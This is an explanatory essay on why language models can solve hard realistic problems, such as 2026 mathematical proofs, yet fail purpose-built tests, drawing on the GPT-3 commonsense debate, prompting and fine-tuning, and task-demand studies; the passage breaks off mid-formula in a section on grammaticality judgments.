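# Why language models can solve realistic problems and fail purpose-built tests of the same ability

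## What the gap is and what it is taken to prove

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how to continue text. Systems built on such models now answer questions, write software and do mathematics, and researchers test them to find out what they can do. The results are often hard to reconcile. A model may solve a new and difficult problem that comes up in ordinary work, then fail a short question written to test an ability the problem required. Some researchers take the failure as proof that the model never had the ability, while others take the success as proof that it did. Both conclusions rest on assumptions that researchers usually leave unstated.

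The contrast was stark in late 2026, when AI models were solving well-known open problems in mathematics. On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced new results in mathematics, computer science and physics. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge put forward in 1991 and which concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the new proof holds in every dimension and also settles two other well-known conjectures. The models produced the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, followed a day later. In September, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's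 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians had settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Strong models from the same year failed everyday questions only a line or two long. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a February test in which only five of 53 models consistently answered that a person who wants a car washed has to drive it to the car wash, however near it is. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests, each with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, caught the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a model had already failed, so the figure does not estimate how often such mistakes happen in daily use.

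The successes and failures often came from different models. The fluid-flow result and a batch of 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October each came from a model that the public could not use, whereas Wu and colleagues tested ordinary commercial models. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent given a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 results. The mathematical systems were not necessarily narrow specialists, since OpenAI credited an earlier result, its May disproof of a conjecture in geometry, to a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. Still, comparing the two sets of headlines doesn't show that any one system both proves theorems and fails at errands. Studying the gap properly requires giving the same model two versions of the same problem.

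### One problem, written two ways

A *naturalistic task* is a problem posed as it would arise in ordinary text or work, with its usual context and purpose. A *stress-test exam* is a set of questions that someone builds to isolate or strain one ability, usually by stripping away context or altering a familiar form. Here is a small invented problem as a naturalistic task:

> The tiler can't start until the plumber has finished, and the painter can't start until the tiler has. The plumber just rang and won't be done before Thursday. Should I still tell the painter to come on Wednesday?

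And here it is as an exam item:

> Q begins only after P ends. R begins only after Q ends. P ends on day 4 or later. Statement: R can begin on day 3. Reply with one word, TRUE or FALSE.

The message and the exam item require the same reasoning but differ in almost every other way. The exam item uses letters instead of trades and numbers instead of weekdays, gives nobody a reason for asking, and accepts only one particular word as the answer. If a model handled the message but failed the exam item, we couldn't tell which of these differences caused the failure.

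A *matched pair* avoids this by using two versions of a problem that differ in only one respect, so that a difference in score can be traced to that respect. For example, the second version could swap the trades for letters and leave the rest of the message as it is, or keep the trades and add only the demand for a one-word reply. That demand is a *task demand*, which is anything a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure.

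It is hard to write two versions of a question that differ only in the constraint being tested. Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs from their first benchmark, in which the second version was supposed to remove one hidden constraint and change nothing else. Only four pairs met the standard they later adopted, which required the two versions to be worded very similarly and differ in length by at most two words. They wrote new pairs for their next benchmark, with edits as small as changing "couch" to "lamp".

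### How a model comes to answer a test question

Most current models learn by predicting the next word. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the model receives a sequence of words w₁, …, wᵢ and tries to predict wᵢ₊₁. It assigns each candidate a probability, P(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁, …, wᵢ), and training adjusts the model so that the words people actually wrote become more probable. A test question is therefore more text to continue, and a tester can score the model either by reading the answer it writes or by checking which of two possible answers it gives a higher probability.

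The *prompt* is the text that a user or tester gives the model. In *zero-shot* testing, the prompt contains the question and perhaps some instructions. In *few-shot* testing, it also contains a few solved examples that show what sort of answer the tester wants. Neither method changes the model itself, whereas *fine-tuning* trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Researchers use *elicitation* to mean any way of getting a model to show an ability, whether through prompts, examples, tools or extra training.

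*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute that shows how much unequal test conditions can affect comparisons between people and language models. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people were better than models at matching verbs to their subjects across several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback on the task, while the models were tested zero-shot, with no examples. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on humans.

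*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that must answer at once can do only a limited amount of computation, and theoretical work shows that many problems with a long chain of dependent steps need more. Each written step adds computation. Developers train reasoning models further for this, typically on worked examples and then on problems whose answers a program can check. A tester can limit how much the model writes before it answers, and Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem under a low limit and solve it under a higher one.

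### Ability and performance

The idea that a system may be able to do more than it shows comes from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, an idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge in actual speech, where memory limits, distractions and slips of the tongue interfere. From here on, this report uses "ability" to mean competence, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions rather than what it does on a given occasion.

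The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the same distinction. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her. Her failure doesn't show that she can't think about beliefs. A model may likewise fail a test because of the format of the prompt or a restriction on its output.

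Someone can perform well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or have the ability and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who cheats and one who knows the material but fails out of nerves. Psychologists watch for both when they study people. With language models, Millière and Rathkopf argue, researchers use the distinction between performance and ability almost exclusively to discount successes. They suspect a decent motive, the wish not to credit machines with human qualities on thin evidence, but they call the result *anthropocentric bias*, which is roughly the habit of judging models by human standards without justification.

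They describe two forms of it. *Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that failing a test of an ability always means the ability is missing. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a success doesn't count if the model used a method that people don't use. They agree with the sceptics that a giant table of memorised sums is not an ability to add, since it doesn't help with sums outside the table. But they think a general method of addition would count as an ability to add, even if no human has ever added that way.

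Their case against auxiliary oversight rests on examples where something other than the tested ability lowered a score. One example uses Huginn, a model that can run its internal computation for more or fewer rounds before it answers. The task was to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. This is close to a perfect matched pair, since only the amount of computation differed.

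Another example comes from small networks trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network can form a general method and still score badly on new sums for a while, because answers it memorised earlier interfere. Its score improves once further training removes the memorised answers. This is good evidence that a network can have an ability that its test scores don't show, but it is weaker evidence about any particular failure of a commercial model, which is far larger and has learned many things at once.

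If every failure can be blamed on something other than a lack of ability, such as nerves in a person, then no failure can count as evidence against the ability. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) note that claims about performance limits need independent support, since otherwise a theorist can invoke them whenever the evidence goes against a favoured view. They add that researchers rarely provide such support even for humans, and that many cognitive scientists doubt that the gap between what people know of their language and how they use it is as wide as Chomsky's followers claim. Millière also questions how well the distinction between competence and performance applies to models. Many human lapses have temporary causes that an experimenter can remove. A badly matched test is not quite the same, and he thinks a network in which several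 internal processes compete to determine the output is a closer parallel.

As independent support for a task demand, Millière and Rathkopf require evidence that the demand lowers the score and that it is conceptually separate from the ability under test. A matched pair can establish the first condition, but the second takes an argument about what the ability is. They regard examining the model's internals as the most direct check, but van Duijn and colleagues observe that the need for access confines most such research to small models and narrow tasks. For the models people argue about most, researchers therefore have to rely mainly on carefully controlled changes to the test.

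Even the result of a well-controlled change can be open to dispute. Wu and colleagues describe the mistakes in their study as a failure of "elicitation, not competence", because the models supplied most of the missing knowledge when asked about it without the misleading request. This is decent evidence that the models had the facts, but it doesn't show that they could use them unprompted while handling a request about something else. One could reasonably say that this ability is what common sense consists of. Few-shot examples raise a similar difficulty, because enough of them might teach a model the task instead of revealing that it could already do it.

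### The argument from failure

Set out in full, the inference from a failed test to a missing ability runs as follows:

1. The model failed the test.
2. The model understood what the test asked for.
3. The test required nothing else that the model lacked.
4. The test items fairly sample the uses of the ability.
5. So the model lacks the ability.

"Understood" is shorthand here. It means only that the prompt conveyed the task to the model, whatever one thinks about machine understanding in general.

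Published arguments tend to go straight from the failure to the conclusion without stating the premises in between. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples: Shojaee and colleagues (2025), who took failures on enlarged logic puzzles to imply that reasoning models do not think, and Tomer Ullman (2023), who used altered stories to test whether models can track what other people believe. It attributes the mistake to treating mental abilities as all or nothing, and grants that the inference would be valid if they were. But the inference would be invalid even then, because a student who knows a theorem can still fail the exam out of nervousness, even if knowing it is all or nothing. Treating the ability as a matter of degree does help clarify the conclusion, since "lacks the ability" might mean that the model has none of it or only that it has less than a typical person,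 but it doesn't establish the premises about instructions and task demands.

Ullman's study also shows how easily two different conclusions can be confused. *Understanding Large Language Models* presents him as concluding that models have no grasp of other minds. Millière and Buckner draw a narrower conclusion from the same experiments. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had done about as well as nine-year-old children on the classic stories. They conclude that this success was not adequate evidence of the ability, because small changes to the stories sharply reduced performance. Such a drop can undermine the evidence that a model has an ability without showing that the model lacks it.

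Failures are still evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) claims only that an isolated failure is rarely enough to overturn an attribution that is otherwise well supported. How much a failure should count depends on how likely it would have been if the model had the ability. In an invented example, a model without the ability would fail an item 95 times in 100, and a model with it would still fail 60 times in 100 because the answer format is awkward. A failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by 95/60, or only about 1.6. If the format were fixed so that a model with the ability failed only 5 times in 100, the same failure would multiply the odds by 19.

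### The argument from success

The inference in the other direction has the same shape:

1. The model passed the test.
2. The model's training text did not contain the answers.
3. The model had no way to get the items right except by using the ability.
4. The test items fairly sample the uses of the ability.
5. So the model has the ability.

Sceptics have examined these premises for years, with good reason. Test questions and their solutions spread across the internet and end up in training text. Models also commonly rely on shortcuts. Li and colleagues point out that a model that has only learned to recommend driving by default will answer the car wash question correctly, but will also recommend driving when the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash.

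The mathematical results of 2026 are unusually hard to explain by copying or shortcuts. Nobody had proved the local smoothing conjecture in all dimensions, so the training text contained no proof to copy, and a complete proof that has been checked line by line is valid even if it was found by a shortcut. But a list of solved problems doesn't show how often attempts failed, and harmonic analysis is not representative of the situations in which people need sensible advice. The results establish an ability to prove hard new theorems under the conditions OpenAI provided, which for the fluid-flow problem included 10,000 agents, but not a general reasoning ability that must appear in every other task.

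van Duijn and colleagues treat the two inferences evenly: passing a single test does not establish a capacity, and failing one does not prove its absence. For most tests that is right. For a verified proof of an open conjecture it seems too cautious, because an ability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and one success that owes nothing to copying or luck shows that such conditions exist. A single failure can't do the same job in reverse, since it says nothing about the conditions that nobody tried.

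## GPT-3 and the first dispute over what failed tests show

An early public dispute over how to read a failed test concerned GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which was ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Unlike the models behind current chatbots, GPT-3 had no special training in following instructions. A user typed the beginning of a text and GPT-3 continued it.

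That August the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on everyday situations. They published all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) and judged 71 of them successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. He ran nearly all of them twice, once with GPT-3 always picking the most probable continuation and once with some randomness allowed, so the 157 tests came from about 80 distinct prompts.

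The totals don't estimate how often GPT-3 failed at common sense, because Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be hard. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones that the game handled well. They didn't count the prompts they dropped. If GPT-3 had always given the same answers as the game, the remaining set would have contained no successes. Marcus and Davis called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the prompts as a benchmark. The argument that followed was about the individual answers.

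### Grape juice and tomato soup

In one prompt, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3's most probable continuation was "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure. They remarked that GPT-3 seemed to treat grape juice as a poison, although shops sell cranberry and grape juice mixed together.

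Marcus and Davis also ran the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. At the same setting, GPT-3 ended all three versions with you in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked all three as successes. Little changed between the versions except the ingredient. A story about someone who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway usually ends badly, and GPT-3 supplied a bad ending whatever the drink contained. Its answers are therefore poor evidence that it had the facts about grape juice wrong or the facts about bleach right.

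The soup prompts describe a diner who has ordered cold tomato soup and has no spoon. The diner tries a fork in one version, and eyeglasses, a napkin and a plate in the other three. Summers-Stay ran each version at both settings, and Marcus and Davis counted two successes and six failures. In one of the failures, GPT-3 wrote that the eyeglasses don't work and that you have to ask your neighbour to share his spoon. They marked it as a failure because, they said, nobody in a restaurant does that.

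The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) had called OpenAI's GPT-3 paper disappointing in May, but objected strongly to how Marcus and Davis graded the model. The blogger argued that a strange continuation suits a strange story, such as one in which someone tries to drink soup with eyeglasses. Another run of the grape juice prompt ended with the look on your brother's face when he catches you. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because the brother had no reason to be concerned, but the passage read to nostalgebraist like an extract from a longer story in which the brother might have one.

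This objection accounts for some of the failures but not all. In one prompt, your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo when you were born, and at the random setting GPT-3 gave Tokyo as your birthplace. No ordinary story would make that answer correct. At the other setting GPT-3 gave Barcelona, so it could produce the correct answer, but not reliably.

Marcus and Davis cared most about whether GPT-3 was dependable. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their MIT Technology Review article on the tests, they anticipated the objection that GPT-3 would pass with better wording, and gave an example where it did. When they added a preamble explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and offered the answers "dangerous" and "safe", GPT-3 correctly called the grape juice mixture safe. They responded that users can't know in advance which wording will work. They also concluded that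 GPT-3 had learned how words go together and nothing about the world.

The point about dependability seems right to me for users. Someone asking what is safe to drink gains nothing from the fact that the model would have answered correctly if they had worded the question differently.

The original failures don't establish that GPT-3 had learned nothing about the world. Its correct answer to the reworded prompt doesn't refute that claim either, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character, and Marcus and Davis quoted the comparison as a reason to distrust the model. But an actor can play a fool without being one, so GPT-3's wrong answers may not show what it had learned, which is close to nostalgebraist's argument.

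### The retest in 2022

Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, took six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed and ran them on a newer version, which he scored at four and a half out of six. He also reran nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2, the previous model, and counted between five and seven correct answers. He paired each of those nine with a similar question to check that OpenAI hadn't just added the published examples to the training text. Alexander saw a cycle in which critics find a trivial task that a model fails, the next model does it, and the critics move on to another. He thought this showed that none of the published failures had revealed a lasting limit, but he didn't think it proved Marcus wrong about intelligence.

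Alexander blamed some of the remaining failures on the questions. Marcus had asked for a continuation of "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", expecting "English", and the newer model wrote "Spanish". But Trenton is in New Jersey, and Americans writing in English rarely say that they speak it fluently. When Alexander changed the prompt to be about the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model continued with "English". He had to reword a prompt about keys left in a pub twice before the model succeeded, which is the sort of search that Marcus and Davis had warned about.

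Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but denied that the underlying problem, the lack of a model of the world, had changed. He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, which was then unreleased, they would find plenty of failures within a day.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran the whole set, 80 prompts this time, at a single setting. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, so the success rate rose from 45% to 50%. With so few prompts, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. They pointed out that Alexander had rerun only old failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. They did find some deterioration. When asked how many frogs are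 on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but now answered five.

The 2020 records show that the problem with Alexander's sample was worse than Davis and Marcus suggested. Two of the four prompts he scored as clearly fixed, one about moving a table through a doorway and one about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, had already succeeded in 2020 at the other setting. If a system's answers vary, rerunning its failures will show some improvement even if the system hasn't changed.

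The grading in the retest was also strict. The newer model suggested asking a waiter for a spoon in response to all four soup prompts. Davis and Marcus still gave all four answers a failing grade, noting that one was fine except that it also suggested a fork. The newer model gave advice instead of telling a story, as the older one had. OpenAI had trained the newer models on answers that people wrote and on people's rankings of the models' own answers. Alexander credited the improvement to size, but a comparison between these two versions can't separate the effect of size from that of the new training.

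### Why a text predictor might not show what it can do

The complaint about the soup prompts has a general form, which nostalgebraist drafted in July 2021 and published that November, unfinished, as *larger language models may disappoint you*. The argument goes like this:

1. Training rewards a model like GPT-3 for guessing how a text continues, not for being correct or sensible.
2. The people who wrote the training text were often ignorant, careless or joking, so predicting it well means predicting mistakes as well as facts.
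3. When a prompt looks like the work of someone who would go wrong, a wrong answer can therefore be the better prediction, even if the model could have produced the right one.
4. A tester who sees the wrong answer can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or had no reason to use it.
5. So prompting tends to understate what a model can do.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but how much prompting understates ability depends on how many failures the third step explains. One example in the same post is a reason for caution. In GPT-3's plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in hospital, and the summary turns without warning into a bland film review. As nostalgebraist says, no one would have written this, even as satire, so it can't be a faithful imitation of a writer's error.

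The proposed remedy is to test models more the way experimenters test animals in a maze with food at the end. nostalgebraist called this *ecological evaluation*, meaning a test in which the model's training signal or reward depends on using the ability. One way is to fine-tune the model on the task. Another is to build the model into an agent that plays a game containing text and earns more reward by using the model's abilities. The wording doesn't have to be realistic, so a puzzle about the letters P, Q and R can be an ecological test if training rewards correct answers. Realistic wording isn't enough either, and a lifelike email doesn't qualify if nothing depends on the reply.

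### Guessing what the tester means

A score on a prompted test depends on both whether the model works out which task the tester has in mind and whether it can do that task. nostalgebraist argued that this causes two errors, and jokingly called both "guess-what-I-mean bias". First, the test underestimates a model's ability because the model sometimes attempts the wrong task. Second, it overstates the benefit of making models larger, because larger models get better at guessing the task as well as doing it, and readers attribute the whole gain to ability.

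Misread prompts can distort scores considerably. Let *g* be the chance that a model takes the prompt as intended, and *a* the chance that it then answers correctly. If it almost never answers correctly when it misreads the prompt, its score is about *g* × *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has *g* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.6, and a large one has *g* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.7. Their scores are 30% and 63%. Both scores are below the models' ability at the task, and the large model's score is more than double the small model's, although their abilities are 70% and 60%.

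### BERT, translation and the presidents

The post's main evidence comes from OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller. Brown and colleagues tested both on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 solved examples of each task in its prompt, and BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning. On the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, while BERT-Large scored 69.6%.

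This led nostalgebraist to conclude that either GPT-3 could do far more than prompting had revealed, or making a model 500 times larger had added hardly any intelligence, and that prompting could never settle which. The comparison with BERT-Large is less even than this suggests, because BERT-Large was fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, enough to teach it a good deal. The post replies that adjusting only a small subset of a model's parameters brings the same benefits as full fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly finds patterns the model already has. It also attributes GPT-3's poor result on word meanings to poor prompts, but Brown and colleagues report trying several phrasings of that task without success.

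The case for translation is stronger, because there the experimenters changed the prompt and left the model alone. OpenAI had found that GPT-3 translated better with more examples, and spoke of "meta-learning", while noting that the term left open whether the model learned new tasks or recognised old ones. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* took up that open question with French sentences to be put into English. The paper (2021) compared OpenAI's style of prompt with a simpler one that used only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. These are the scores for the larger of its two models, in BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one:

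| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's style | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

With the simpler prompt, ten examples barely improved the translations, and a single example made them worse. The model sometimes treated the lone example as an earlier part of the same story instead of as a separate translation. In a blog post building on the paper, the pseudonymous writer janus reported that when the model failed without examples, it often didn't attempt a translation and instead wrote another French sentence or only a line break. An average score hides this because a mix of good translations and non-attempts can score the same as uniformly mediocre translations. As nostalgebraist argued, the model can't have been learning French from a hundred sentences, so it must have been using the examples to recognize that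 someone wanted a translation.

A later experiment fits that reading. In *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) corrupted one side of the example translations at a time. Corrupting the source sentences had surprisingly little effect, while corrupting the translations could drastically reduce the quality of the model's output. If the model had been learning from the examples how to map one language onto the other, both sides should have mattered.

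Examples may sometimes do more than identify the task. The paper on prompts tested only one language pair, and on its smaller model, ten examples in OpenAI's style narrowly beat the simple prompt with no examples. Brown and colleagues also gave GPT-3 words with punctuation or spaces inserted between the letters and asked for the originals. It recovered 8% with no examples and 67% with many. They took this as a sign that GPT-3 was learning during the test, since such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. Clearer instructions might have closed part of the gap between the two scores.

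The post's last example is a test about US presidents. An OpenAI paper on scaling had reported that small models answered "George Washington" whichever president the question asked for, and that only models with around 3 billion parameters got the order right. nostalgebraist instead gave models a list of presidents with their dates in office and checked which name they predicted next. The smaller GPT-2 models often ranked the right name among their ten likeliest guesses, even when it wasn't first. This suggests that the question-and-answer format had hidden some knowledge, but perhaps not much. Lists of presidents are common on the internet, and a model can continue one from memory without being able to say who the second president was. Ranking the right name in the top ten is also weak evidence of knowledge when there have been fewer than fifty presidents.

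### How well the argument has lasted

A reader of the post objected that fine-tuning, too, might fail to reach an ability that a model has. Nostalgebraist agreed that any test can miss an ability, but argued that fine-tuning at least has the right structure, because a model that leaves a useful ability unused during training earns less reward than it could. That makes a failure after fine-tuning more informative than a failure after one prompt. But training may still not find the ability, especially if a shortcut earns the same reward. Brown and colleagues warn that fine-tuned models can exploit accidental patterns in a benchmark and so score higher than their grasp of the task warrants. A success after fine-tuning also doesn't show whether the model already had the ability or acquired it during the fine-tuning.

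As nostalgebraist acknowledged, searching for a better prompt has its own drawback. A person who rewords a question until the model succeeds contributes knowledge of language and of the answer, so the result partly measures the person. Researchers comparing models should at least search equally thoroughly for each one.

The argument applies less directly to current models, because developers now train them to answer questions and carry out requests. A wrong answer is therefore harder to explain as a good imitation of a confused author. A model may still fail because the prompt was unclear, or because training on people's preferences rewarded something other than the best answer it could give. But anyone who excuses a failure this way now has to show that one of these things happened, and can't just point out that language models predict text.

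The post's forecasts have proved less accurate than its account of testing. In 2021 nostalgebraist expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal", no smarter in kind than GPT-2, and too weak at abstract reasoning to achieve much with it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 exceed that last prediction, but the systems that produced them were trained in reasoning as well as being larger, so the proofs don't show what size alone would have achieved. In notes added on publication, nostalgebraist withdrew the claim that no one knew what GPT-3-style models could do under ecological evaluation, because P-tuning, a method that uses training to find an effective prompt, had already made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. Another note qualified the claim that abilities almost never appear suddenly as models grow, because early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection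 of varied tasks, included two tasks on which performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

Marcus's prediction that critics would keep finding simple failures has held up better than the conclusion he drew from them. Critics were still finding such failures in 2026, as the car wash question showed. In 2022 he saw "zero qualitative change" between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and expected the models to stay unreliable because they lacked a sound foundation. The simple failures did persist, but they were a poor guide to how capable the technology could become.

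## Difficulty added by the test's instructions and answer format

The argument over GPT-3 was partly about whether a failed prompt had conveyed the task. Psychologists have long had the same argument about children. A three-year-old may fail a test because they misunderstand the question, have to remember too much at once, or can't hold back the first answer that comes to mind. These are all task demands, and *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies the psychologists' idea to language models. One of its examples is that babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can talk, so a vocabulary test that required speech would miss what they know.

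A task demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds a task demand, because the child now has to read as well as add. Larger numbers also make the test harder, but they add no task demand because the extra difficulty is in the arithmetic itself. Reading would not be a task demand in a reading test, where it is the ability being measured.

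The *demand gap* is the score on the format with fewer demands minus the score on the format with more. The earlier formula for misread prompts, *g* × *a*, needs only one more factor to show how such a gap can arise:

score = *u* × *a* × *d*

Here *u* replaces *g* as the chance that the model understands the task, *a* is the chance that it has the ability an item needs, and *d* is the chance that it answers in the required form. Suppose, for illustration, that *u* is 0.6 and that *a* and *d* are both 0.9. The score is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 49%. If clearer instructions raise *u* to 0.95, the score rises by 28 points to 77%, although the model's ability hasn't changed.

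Testers can't separate the three factors from a single score. An ability of 0.6 with good instructions (*u* = 0.9) would also produce 49%, so they need to compare formats.

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, so that a model is no more likely to misunderstand the items it couldn't have solved anyway. This may not be true of real items. If the model misunderstood every item that was beyond it, the first score would be 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The formula also ignores lucky guesses. On a question with two options, a model that goes wrong at any step and then guesses will be right half the time. This raises the two scores to 74% and 88% and halves the gap to 14 points, so multiple choice can make the effect of bad instructions look smaller.

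### Four abilities in two formats

Hu and Frank tested 13 models from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral), with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. All were *base models*, which, like the original GPT-3, have had no training in following instructions. Each of four abilities had a format with more demands and one with fewer:

| Ability | Material | More demands | Fewer demands |
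|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Grids of digits with an entry missing | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
| Word prediction | Passages without their last word | Ask which word comes next, then measure the right word's probability | Measure the right word's probability straight after the passage |
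| Grammar | Pairs of sentences, one of them ungrammatical | Ask which sentence is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In one of the puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

The formats with fewer demands generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. A gap measured in percentage points must shrink as the scores in both formats approach 100%, so Hu and Frank compared accuracies in *log odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% (0.75) is larger than a rise from 50% to 60% (0.41). For word prediction, they used the difference in the log probability of the right word.

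The link between size and the gap was statistically significant for analogies (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (*p* = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. The Pythia models' gaps stayed fairly flat. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots of one OLMo model, taken at different points in training, on analogies and word prediction. Both abilities appeared earlier in the format with fewer demands. The size at which an ability seems to emerge can therefore depend on the test's format.

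Hu and Frank explain the pattern by proposing that larger models have more resources to spare for the extra work, such as interpreting a question about a sentence or keeping a result available while processing other text. In the formula, small models would have a low *u* and *d* as well as a lower *a*. The experiments support the pattern more strongly than they support this explanation. Hu and Frank acknowledge that their idea of a task demand is informal, and they judged demands to be low when a format resembled the model's training or narrowed the possible answers.

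Limiting the answer choices can also make a model look more capable than it is. On the reflective puzzles, the small models ranked the right answer slightly above the tempting one, but they ranked other, stranger answers above both. The two-way comparison left out those other answers, so a small model could pass without coming close to solving the puzzle. Some of the gap on these puzzles probably comes from undeserved credit in the easier format.

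### Asking about grammar and measuring it

Researchers have disagreed about whether to test a model's grammar by asking it questions or by measuring its probabilities. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and the early ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57% of the time and answered yes to 75% of the questions. The newer GPT-3 version, davinci3, answered yes to 89%, so it got almost all the grammatical sentences right but fewer than one in five of the ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers from one repetition to the next. Eighty people who judged the same sentences were more consistent and far better at spotting the ungrammatical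 ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to the errors in the ungrammatical sentences.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests more than grammar, since a model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, as in "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Then they checked which sentence in each pair the model gave the higher probability. The GPT-3 models scored at or near the maximum on everything except centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. People did no better than chance on those sentences either, getting 47.1% correct.

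In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that people had judged sentences one at a time, while the models got credit for comparing two. The team argued that if probability reflects grammar, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off it could find sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for one GPT-3 version and 58% for the other.

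Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explained why no good cut-off should be expected. In their account, a writer starts with a message *m*, which has some probability *P(m)* of coming up. The writer usually expresses it grammatically but makes an error with a small probability *ε*, and the error can take any of *K* forms. Leaving aside other messages that might produce the same words, the probabilities are roughly:

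- grammatical sentence: *P(m)* × (1 − *ε*)
- the same sentence with one particular error: *P(m)* × (1 − *ε*) × *ε*/*K*

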